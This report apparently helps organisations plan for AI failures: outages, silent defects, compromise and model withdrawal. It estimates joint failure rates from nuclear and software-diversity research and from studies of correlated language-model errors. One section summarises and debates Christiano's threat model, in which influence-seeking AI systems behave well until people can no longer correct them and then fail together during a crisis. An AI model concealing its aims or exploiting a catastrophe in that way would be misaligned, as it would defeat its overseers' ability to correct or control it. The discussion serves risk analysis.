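| Warning | None (E) | None (A) | None (A) | From none to six months (E) |
| Detection | Easy, within minutes (E) | Hard, because most answers still look right (A) | Very hard until the attacker acts (A) | Easy, because someone announces it (E) |
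| Time to restore | One day to clear the backlog (A) | Hours to bring back the old version, weeks to check past work (A) | One month to rebuild systems and replace access keys (A) | Three months to move to another model (A) |

The outage column starts from 3 September 2026, when three providers were down together for at most an hour and a half. The July failure at OpenAI's unnamed infrastructure provider lasted nearly seven hours. Three days is about ten times that, and far longer than any AI outage described here. It is still reasonable to plan for, because a fire or flood at a large data centre could take much longer to repair, and three days is long enough to show whether staff can keep working by hand after the first night.

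The one-month duration for a silent defect comes from an incident Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. The earliest fault began in early August, and engineers fixed it about a month later. They had full access to the system and many complaints to work from. A hospital could take longer to deal with a subtler fault if it had neither that access nor as many complaints.

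Restoring the old version might take an afternoon, but somebody then has to find the errors. If a hospital runs 400 prescriptions a day through a faulty checker for 30 days, it has 12,000 prescriptions to review. At five minutes each, the review would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours.

The LiteLLM attack shows how one compromised component can reach users of many different models. Three months is a guess at how long a compromise would stay hidden. An attacker who wants to steal passwords will probably act at once, but one who wants to disrupt a country may wait for a crisis.

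No entry in the bottom row is supported by evidence, though some are among the most useful numbers for choosing a backup. This row is the easiest to improve, because an organisation can move one real task to a second model and measure how long staff take to trust the results.

The table gives no likelihoods. The UK register gives likelihoods for accidents and natural hazards over five years but for malicious risks over two, because threats from people change faster. Two years is a sensible limit for compromise, and probably for withdrawal too, since governments and companies can change their policies quickly. Even for outages, a five-year estimate would have to cover models that don't exist yet.

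Planners should also vary their scenarios. Before Covid-19, Britain based its worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that officials have since widened their approach to cover all five routes of transmission. The National Audit Office similarly warns against relying on a single space weather scenario. For AI, one useful variation is an outage in which the models come back slow and overloaded. Another is a defect that affects two providers' models at once, which would defeat any check that only compares their answers.

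### When a model is withdrawn

Governments and suppliers have already taken working models away from their users. The largest case began as a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

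Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Contractors that used Claude therefore had to prepare to lose it without knowing whether they would. The model still worked as well as before, and customers with no government business could keep using it.

Other users have had much less notice. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once. It restored the service four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other countries it doesn't serve that it would block their access to its API in about two weeks. A year later the company behind the programming tool Windsurf said that Anthropic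 had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. There were reports at the time that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

These cases support the spread of warning times in the table, though they are too few to show which is typical. The causes were a privacy complaint, a policy on countries, a rival's takeover bid and a dispute about weapons, so nobody could have predicted any of them from a model's reliability record. Six months may be enough to choose and test a replacement, but five days is not, so an organisation that can't tolerate a gap in service has to test the replacement in advance.

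### Failure during a wider crisis

All four scenarios assume that the rest of the world is working normally. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the most dangerous time for automated systems to fail would be during another emergency, such as a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack.

Developers train AI by trying out huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeping whatever scores well. Christiano argues that some of the resulting systems may seek influence for its own sake, and that these would score well too, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would behave at first, because people could still shut down any that didn't. People would fix the small failures, and so might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them into depending less on AI.

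Christiano argues that society would eventually rely on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. A local shock would make a few systems fail. Their failures would push other systems into situations unlike anything in their training, and those would start to fail too.

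Robin Hanson, an economist, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that the story doesn't fit what economists know about agents, the people we hire to act for us. Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* quotes Hanson's example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs help managing a fortune. Hanson says it is "far from obvious" that the child is worse off with more capable helpers.

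Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020) tests this reply against the economic research. That research can't settle the question for either side, because economists' models rarely include agents smarter than their employers and the results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. The child's helpers are also separate people, whereas a society that runs on a few models has, in effect, hired the same helper many times.

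Others doubted that the systems would turn on people at the same time. In the comments under Christiano's post, Richard Ngo argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He added that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The main question is how much coordination the systems would need, which depends partly on how different they are. Rival systems would have to reach some kind of agreement, but copies of one model might act alike without one because they respond to the same events in the same way.

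Ngo later objected, more practically, that the story doesn't specify what the failing systems would do or whether they would need control of armies or basic infrastructure. Without such details, nobody can estimate how likely the story is. Christiano gives no probability, and accepts that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely.

Planners can use part of the argument without accepting all of it, because models don't need goals of their own to fail together in a crisis. In a flood, a hospital's AI might have to handle unfamiliar injuries, records from evacuated care homes and twice the normal number of requests, and every hospital using the same model would have the same trouble. The guide to the 2026 register already advises operators of critical infrastructure to consider how their plans would work if several emergencies happened at once. For AI, that means running each of the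 four scenarios a second time with a flood, a cyberattack or a power cut already under way. A severe solar storm would also be suitable, because it could cut power to data centres while disrupting aircraft and satellites.

If Christiano is right about influence-seeking systems, this kind of planning is not enough. Such systems would behave well in every test and fail only when people could no longer recover. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without a large effort to reduce their dependence on automation, and that effort might be very expensive.

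### Where the comparison breaks down

Magnetic observatories have recorded solar storms since the 1850s, and tree rings and ice cores preserve evidence of radiation storms over thousands of years. The Sun is also effectively the same now as it was during the Carrington event. Records of AI outages cover only a few years, and the models, data centres and number of users have changed enormously in that time, so nobody can use these records to calculate how severe a once-in-a-century AI failure would be.

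It can therefore be better to start from the harm than from the length of the worst outage. A hospital can ask how long each service could continue without AI before patients came to harm, and then judge whether an outage that long is plausible. If prescription checks become unsafe after six hours, the July failure is already long enough to plan for, and the hospital can decide later whether to plan for three days or five.

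AI failures also differ from storms because some are caused by attackers, who adapt to people's preparations. If every bank publishes a plan to switch from one provider to another, an attacker has a reason to compromise the second provider first, or the gateway between them. An organisation can share its general scenarios while keeping the details of its backups private, much as the UK publishes a risk register but keeps the fuller assessment behind it classified. Accidental defects don't adapt to plans, but they do change. A provider may fix one defect and introduce another in the same update, so test results from last spring may be a poor guide to the model in use today.

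AI failures vary in how much warning they give, so the contrast with space weather isn't simple. An outage usually gives none, like a solar flare, while the withdrawal of a model may give months, which is longer than any solar storm does. Silent defects and compromises differ most from space weather, because they can go unnoticed even after they begin. A power company will know that a storm has hit it, even if it had no warning, but a hospital with a defective model may have no warning and then see no sign of trouble for weeks. The hospital therefore can't rely on a plan that begins when somebody raises the alarm.

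AI planners have one advantage over space weather planners, who can't stop a solar storm or shorten it. An AI provider can try an update on a few customers before giving it to everyone, and a customer who has kept access to the previous version may be able to go back to it the same day.

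## Estimating how often systems fail together

We still need to estimate how likely the four AI scenarios are. For a planner deciding whether a backup is worth having, the most useful estimate is the joint failure rate, J, which is how often every system in a group fails on the same task or at the same time. Nuclear engineers have estimated J for pumps and valves since the 1970s, and software researchers measured it for computer programs in the 1980s. AI researchers have begun to measure how often models are wrong on the same task, but there is very little data on how often they are down at the same time.

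### The beta-factor and alpha-factor models

Suppose a component fails with probability Q each time someone needs it. The beta-factor model splits these failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that also take down every duplicate, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that affect one component alone. Two duplicates can therefore fail together because a shared cause strikes, which has probability βQ, or because each happens to fail for its own reasons. Adding the two gives

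J ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, J is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108. If the failures were independent, J would be 0.0001, so sharing a tenth of the causes makes joint failure about eleven times as likely. Adding a third duplicate lowers J by only about 7%, to 0.001 + 0.009³, whereas with independent failures it would make J a hundred times smaller.

The model is popular because it needs only one number besides Q. But it assumes that a shared cause always disables every duplicate, which is partly why it predicts little benefit from adding a third.

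The alpha-factor model drops this assumption and uses a separate fraction for each size of failure. α₁ is the fraction of failure events that hit one component, α₂ is the fraction that hit two, and so on. If the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events, of which 95 hit one pump, 3 hit two and 2 hit all three, then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.03 and α₃ is 0.02.

An analyst who applied the beta-factor model to the same records would count 107 pump failures, 12 of them in shared events, and so set β at about 0.11. The model would then treat those 12 failures as four events that each took out three pumps. This raises the number of events in which all three pumps fail from two to four, but lowers the number in which at least two fail from five to four. The model would therefore overstate how often shared events disable a plant that can run on one pump, and understate it for a plant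 that needs two.

Both models depend on records of real failures. According to the NRC, staff at the Idaho National Laboratory search failure reports from American nuclear plants for events with a shared cause and enter them in a database, which analysts use to estimate the factors. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer version of the alpha factor method that also accounts for why the components failed. People planning for AI failures would need something similar, because two AI models might share most of their power cuts but none of their faulty updates, and a single β would not show the difference.

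### Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

Copies of one program share all its mistakes, so in the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The computer scientists hoped that teams who never spoke to one another would write programs that failed independently.

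Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope was misplaced. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a program written in this way fails on a given input. For that one input, two separately written programs do fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

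where p is the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a typical program, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than p² in any realistic case, even if the teams worked in perfect isolation.

For example, suppose two programs each fail half the time on the same hard 10% of inputs and never on the rest. Each has an overall failure rate of 0.05, so if their failures were independent, both would fail at a rate of 0.05², or 0.0025. But they can fail only on the hard inputs, where both fail a quarter of the time, so the true rate is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is ten times higher. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too is 50% instead of 5%.

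Extra programs help more in this example than in the beta-factor model, because each one halves J. If the programs failed independently, each one would divide J by twenty. But if some inputs made every program fail, J could never fall below those inputs' share of all inputs.

The formula also assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a later refinement by Littlewood and Miller that lets difficulty differ between teams. If each program had its own hard 10% of inputs and the two sets didn't overlap, the programs would never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

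### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any book but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

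Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. They actually did so on 1,255 cases, and eight programs failed at once on two of them.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The program has to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Shared teaching doesn't explain such overlaps, because the common mistakes that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis were all made by students from both universities.

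Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment for years. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that students had written small programs with no required method and too little testing, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

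In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates. They added that UCLA's flight-control study had counted similar faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that its 64-page specification had dictated much of the design, which left little room for the programs to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs written under a process much like UCLA's, in which a team that included Kelly also found that the failures were not independent.

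Bishop gives a better reason to think the missile problem was an extreme case. Many of the problem's outputs are true if any one of several conditions is true, so a program can get one condition wrong and still give the right output if another is true. Unrelated mistakes in two programs therefore tend to be masked on the same inputs and to cause failures on the same inputs. But NASA's programs had little of this masking, and they still failed together.

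The average student program failed on 0.07% of cases. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate about 18-fold, to 0.004%. Knight and Leveson's failure counts imply that the rate would have been only about 0.0001% if the programs had failed independently.

Other experiments found different gains. Bishop reports a thirteenfold improvement in a later flight-control project with stricter testing, but only a fourfold improvement for NASA's programs, although figures that Knight and Leveson quote for the NASA programs imply a factor of thirty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that diversity clearly helps but that researchers disagree about how much.

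Knight and Leveson were therefore right that nobody should assume that failures are independent. Their critics may also have been right that a more careful process reduces the overlap, though their evidence at the time didn't show it.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million random cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest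 circle that contains them.

Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 put together, and without it the average for a single program would have been only 173. A longer entry test would have removed it with less effort. A program that fails 1% of the time has roughly a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 random tests, and almost no chance of passing 1,000.

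In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 tasks. They found that a majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of three did about as well, at 43%.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a task allows, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument would suggest. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score Nogueira and colleagues use rises with the number of tests, which probably explains part of the increase. They also left out tasks that nearly every program passed or failed, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

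### When models give the same wrong answer

Most uses of AI involve answers to questions, not programs that somebody can test beforehand. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would give 33%. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picking. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

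Random picking is a low baseline for how often models choose the same wrong answer. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and some are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance.

The 60% is also easy to mistake for J. Suppose two models are both wrong on 2% of a hospital's questions. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer on 1.2% of all questions and different wrong answers on 0.8%. A hospital that calls a pharmacist whenever the models disagree would catch the 0.8% and miss the 1.2%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise separately measures how often two models are both wrong and how often their wrong answers match.

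In some professional fields the agreement is even higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so J was 1.6%. But a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A low J means that some model in the group usually has the right answer, but users still need a way to tell which one.

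*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all three models in a group gave the same wrong answer to medical questions about 6% of the time on average. Giving the models reference documents did not reduce this rate, and in the group of the most advanced models it reached 9% with the documents. A hospital that accepted any answer all three models agreed on would have accepted all of these errors.

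Models also make similar mistakes when they aren't given a list of options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, which tended to be too high or too low on the same items. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 when the most extreme items were given less weight. Averaging the models' estimates doesn't help much if they are all too low.

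### When every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured J directly by giving 67 models from 21 providers the same questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and counting how often all of them were wrong. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions, so J = 0.052, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.081. In practice, a backup group would be much smaller, but any two or three of these models would have a J at least this high on these questions, because they all failed on the same 17.

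Chen compared this result with a prediction from pairwise correlations, which researchers usually report. The prediction uses a statistical model that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also describes. Each AI model gets a score on each question, and its answer is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the AI models, and the rest is specific to each one. The more strongly the errors correlate, the larger the common part is.

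Chen's prediction for J, based on the correlations between all 2,211 pairs, was 0.023, less than half the observed figure. A simpler version, which used one average correlation for all pairs, was right for groups of two but increasingly too low for larger groups.

Chen attributes the gap to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong. If these questions make up a share π of the total, and the models otherwise err independently, then adding models brings J down towards π but never below it. The beta-factor model has the same structure, with βQ as the lower limit.

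There is serious reason to doubt the exact figure of 0.052. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so it looks as if every model failed the question. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 model scored 97.3% on MATH-500, which leaves about 14 wrong answers in the full set of 500. It would be strange if 67 models in 2026, many of them much stronger than R1, had all failed the same 17 questions in a subset of 330. Chen's best model also scored only 83.6%. Probably either Chen's automatic marking rejected some correct answers or some models ran out of space before they finished.

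This matters because the excess over the pairwise prediction is only nine or ten questions. Answer keys are also often imperfect. An audit in the study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5% of its items as possible errors in the key, although these weren't the main source of shared error in that study.

Chen's other tests support the general finding, though with even fewer failures. On hard programming problems, which a computer marks by running the code, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63, so J was 0.079 (0.026 to 0.176). On 79 graduate-level science questions, J was about zero with multiple-choice answers and 0.127 when the models had to write their own. Luck explains part of the difference, because if 20 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all of them miss is only 0.3%. A low J from a multiple-choice test can therefore understate how often models will all fail on the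 open questions that a planner's staff will ask.

### Why pairwise figures cannot determine J

Even perfect knowledge of every pair would not be enough to calculate J for three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C each answer 100 questions. The table shows two possible sets of results:

| Who is wrong | Questions in set 1 | Questions in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 10 |
| A and B only | 10 | 0 |
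| A and C only | 10 | 0 |
| B and C only | 10 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| C only | 0 | 10 |
| Nobody | 70 | 60 |

In both sets, every model is wrong on 20 questions and every pair is wrong together on 10, so all the pairwise correlations are identical. But J is 0% in set 1 and 10% in set 2.

Which set is better also depends on how an organisation uses the models. With a majority vote, set 1 is worse despite its lower J, because at least two of its models are wrong on 30 questions, compared with 10 in set 2. Set 1 is better if staff can recognise a wrong answer and try the next model, because one of its three models always has the right answer.

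With one main model and one backup, pairwise figures cover the whole group. An organisation with three or more models has to run them all on the same tasks and count how often they all fail together. It should use its own tasks, because a J measured on competition mathematics may be far too high or too low for discharge letters.

The number of tasks limits how small a J the planner can establish. If no joint failures occur in n tasks, the planner can be about 95% confident that J is below 3/n. A run of 300 tasks without a joint failure is compatible with a J of nearly 1%, and ruling out a J of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such tasks. Someone also has to determine the right answer to each task, and doing so for 3,000 prescriptions would take a pharmacist a lot of time.

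### Outages need their own data

All these AI experiments measure wrong answers, so they can't show whether two services go down together. Researchers running a benchmark normally repeat a failed request or leave the question out. Chen's 330 questions are those for which every model had a result, so an outage would not appear in the data. Ron and colleagues state that their study does not cover network outages.

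Whether two models tend to go down together may be largely unrelated to whether they tend to give the same wrong answers. One model can be a good backup for another in an outage but a poor check on its answers, or the reverse.

The existing outage figures are too limited to give a reliable estimate of how often AI systems fail together, as a rough calculation shows. At their recent uptimes, ChatGPT and Claude would be down at the same time for about three minutes in 90 days if their outages were independent. On 3 September 2026, their outages overlapped for between 34 and 93 minutes, which is 7% to 20% of ChatGPT's downtime in a typical 90 days. If the overlap had a shared cause, which nobody has shown, a β of about 0.1 would be believable for the pair. But one morning can't establish a rate, since another like it would double the estimate and 90 days without one would put it at zero.

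A proper estimate would need the following records for every large provider:

- when each failure began and ended, measured from outside by the same test at least once a minute
- which model, region and route (website, app or API) failed
- slow and partial failures as well as complete ones
- the cause, and the name of any outside supplier involved
- how much traffic each service received while a rival was down

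Status pages provide some of this, but each company decides what to post and when.

Collecting enough data also takes too long. If two providers share two outages a year, recording ten takes five years, and AI systems change too fast for that. Nuclear analysts study rare events by pooling records from many plants. A regulator could pool records from many pairs of AI providers, though it would have to account for some pairs having much more in common than others.

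Until such records exist, a planner can try several values of β and see whether the decision changes. Take two services that are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year:

| β | Both down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4.6 hours |
| 0.3 | 13 hours |

Joint downtime is about 60 times as long with a β of 0.3 as with complete independence. A clinic that could work by hand for 13 hours in a row can buy the second service without knowing β. An emergency department that can manage for only one hour can't rely on the second service without evidence that β is close to 0.01, and no provider has published such evidence.

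## Choosing differences that reduce shared failure

A planner who can't measure β can still try to lower it by choosing a second system that shares as little as possible with the first. It is hard to know which differences matter. For example, two models from rival companies may both misread the same smudged scan, and two copies of one model may usefully disagree if each sees a different record. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly by judgement, and AI researchers have recently begun to collect data on it.

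### When a reactor needs diversity

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains the current American policy on common-cause failure in digital control systems. The policy has four points:

1. The applicant assesses whether the plant has enough layers of protection and enough diversity, in as much depth as the risk deserves.
2. The applicant analyses each common-cause failure that the assessment raises, using realistic assumptions, a risk calculation or both.
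3. For each failure, the applicant shows that the plant can prevent it or limit its effects, or that it adds little to the plant's risk.
4. The control room has displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions, and these are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. (The applicant may propose another arrangement if the plant would be as safe.)

Since a 2023 revision, the applicant has to add a diverse means only if a failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and no other measure has been shown to deal with it. The diverse means can be manual if people can act in time, and it can do a different job from the system that failed. For example, a hospital that loses its AI prescription checker could dispense only low-risk drugs until the checker returns. This would protect patients from much of the same danger without checking prescriptions, and it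 might be easier to arrange than a second checker.

Testing can replace diversity in a reactor only if it covers every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Engineers can test a simple device this thoroughly, since ten on/off switches have only 1,024 combinations. A model that accepts any text has too many possible inputs, so an AI buyer can't substitute testing for diversity, however good the test results are.

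The buyer can still show that some failures don't matter much. The NRC contrasts the system that shuts down a reactor with the chiller that cools the control room. If the chiller fails, staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down if they must. A hospital may be able to make the same case for a tool that writes discharge letters, if a day's delay does little harm. But a system connected to a more important one needs the more demanding assessment. If the letter-writing tool can edit the medication list that the prescription checker uses, the hospital should assess the tool as strictly as the checker.

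Diverse systems also need to be independent. Under the NRC's criteria, diverse parts of a control system can't share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure would stop the safety function, or a maintenance tool that could damage them all. Two different models behind one gateway would not meet these criteria.

### Seven kinds of difference

The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007) is an attempt to define how much diversity is enough, using seven attributes in which two systems can differ. It dates from 2010 and covers reactor controls, so the AI column below is a suggested adaptation.

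| Attribute | Example in a reactor | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analogue circuits and a digital computer | A different architecture, or software that isn't a language model |
| Equipment manufacturer | Two suppliers | Two developers |
| Logic processing equipment | Two types of processor | Different chips and data centres |
| Function | Control rods and boron, which both stop the reaction | Checking a prescription and capping the dose |
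| Life-cycle | Separate design and testing teams | Different training data, and different people writing the instructions and tests |
| Logic | Different algorithms | A different method of reasoning, such as applying fixed rules |
| Signal | Temperature and pressure readings | Different evidence, such as a scanned letter and the pharmacy's own records |

Within each attribute, the manual ranks the options by how much they are likely to help. Under "equipment manufacturer", two fundamentally different designs from one company rank above the same design from two companies. This matters for AI because two developers may adapt the same open model and sell the results under different names. By the manual's ranking, a hospital that bought both would have less diversity than one that bought two unrelated systems from a single developer.

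The manual then combines the attributes into three strategies. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, where an analogue system backs up a computer. The second pairs two kinds of digital technology, such as an ordinary processor and a chip whose circuits engineers configure for the task. The third uses two different processors of the same kind. Two large language models probably belong in the third group, because most have similar architectures and were trained on much of the same text. Besides varying the technology, all three strategies use different design companies, functions and signals.

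These strategies rest on expert judgement and on what other plants and industries do. The manual draws on British research that found nobody could prove deliberately different systems fail independently, or calculate how much each difference contributes. The NRC's 2024 guidance says that nobody has benchmarked the manual's method for scoring diversity, and that applicants shouldn't rely on it alone. A planner can therefore use the seven attributes as a checklist but shouldn't add them up into a score.

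Plant operators who used an earlier version of the list mostly claimed diversity of people, because that claim caused the least uncertainty with the regulator. AI buyers may similarly be tempted to rely on diversity of developers, because the developer's name is on the contract while the training data is usually secret.

### How deliberate differences can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different methods, A and B. The methods might use different programming languages, tools or kinds of testing. Each method has its own probability of failure on a given input, θ_A or θ_B. For that one input, both programs fail with probability θ_A × θ_B. Averaging over all inputs gives

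J = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the two average failure rates. The last term is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Eckhardt and Lee's formula has a variance here instead. Because a covariance can be negative, two deliberately different methods can fail together less often than independent ones.

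Suppose again that two programs each fail half the time on a hard 10% of inputs and never on the rest. What matters is how many hard inputs they have in common:

| Inputs that are hard for both | J |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same hard inputs) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.25%, as if independent |
| 0.5% | 0.125% |
| None | 0 |

Even halving the overlap halves J, so a second method can be well worth having without coming near independence.

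Different methods don't guarantee a small overlap in failures, although Littlewood and Miller argue that different decisions during development make different behaviour likely. They also found the best way to allocate diversity for certain systems that work as long as one of their programs does, but found no simple rule for a majority vote among three. Theory is therefore more useful to a hospital with one main system and one backup than to a hospital that takes a vote.

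If the overlap is large and one method is worse than the other, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two programs built separately with the better method. J for the mixed pair can be as high as the geometric mean of the two same-method figures. For example, if pairs built with method A fail together 0.1% of the time and pairs built with method B 0.9% of the time, a mixed pair could fail together 0.3% of the time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case, which implies that adding a second method can't do worse than using the first one twice. That is true if the methods are equally good, but it can be false if the second is worse.

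Littlewood and colleagues point out that developers can rarely estimate θ, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, because that would take many separately written programs. This is easier with AI. For example, a hospital can run two candidate models ten times each on a thousand old prescriptions and see which prescriptions both models often get wrong.

### Does a different company help?

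In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested how similarly AI models trade. They gave seven models 64 market situations with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions, and averaged each model's five responses to each situation. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. Across the 21 pairs of models, more capable models traded more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

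This limits how much an organisation can gain by averaging many models. If the leftover behaviour of each model has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the average of N models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half the variance.

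The finding about companies is much weaker than it looks. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them contain only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to show that the company doesn't matter. The finding about capability is stronger, but less capable models may respond more erratically, which would lower their correlation with any other model. Similar trading isn't always a shared mistake, since two models may both be responding sensibly to the same trend.

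In Kim and colleagues' much larger comparison, models from the same company did agree more. More accurate models also agreed more, as in the simulated market. A second company is therefore worth having, other things being equal, but it offers less protection if both models are among the best available. It also doesn't help with questions that every model gets wrong, such as those Chen found across 21 providers.

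A weak model can be a worse backup than a strong one even when its errors are less correlated with the main model's. Suppose the main model is wrong on 2% of prescriptions. A strong second model is also wrong on 2%, including half of the main model's errors, so J is 1%. A weak one is wrong on 10%, including 60% of the main model's errors, so J is 1.2%. The correlation with the main model's errors is about 0.49 for the strong model and only 0.24 for the weak one, even though the weak one misses more of those errors.

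### Measuring difference from the answers

Developers seldom reveal enough to show how different two models are, but buyers can compare what the models write. The measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses file compression. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when a program compresses them together. If the compressed texts take up x and y bytes separately, with x the smaller, and z bytes together, their distance is

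(z − x)/y

For example, two texts that compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. If they compress to 550 bytes together, the distance is 0.3. Some of this distance reflects only length and common characters, so the researchers also scramble each text and remove the part of the distance that the scrambled versions predict. The rest reflects how the models put their answers together.

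They applied this to 38 models from 20 providers, using answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Pairs of models that wrote more differently also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after allowing for how capable the models were and how far their answers differed in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). It weakened to about −0.11 with one of the better ways of measuring meaning, but strengthened to around −0.3 in a version that removed each model's general habits.

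The practical gain was also modest. The researchers picked the 200 most diverse groups of five models and compared them with equally capable groups. Under a majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 12.7, and 72.4 right answers instead of 71.6. When at least four models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more reliable on those they did answer.

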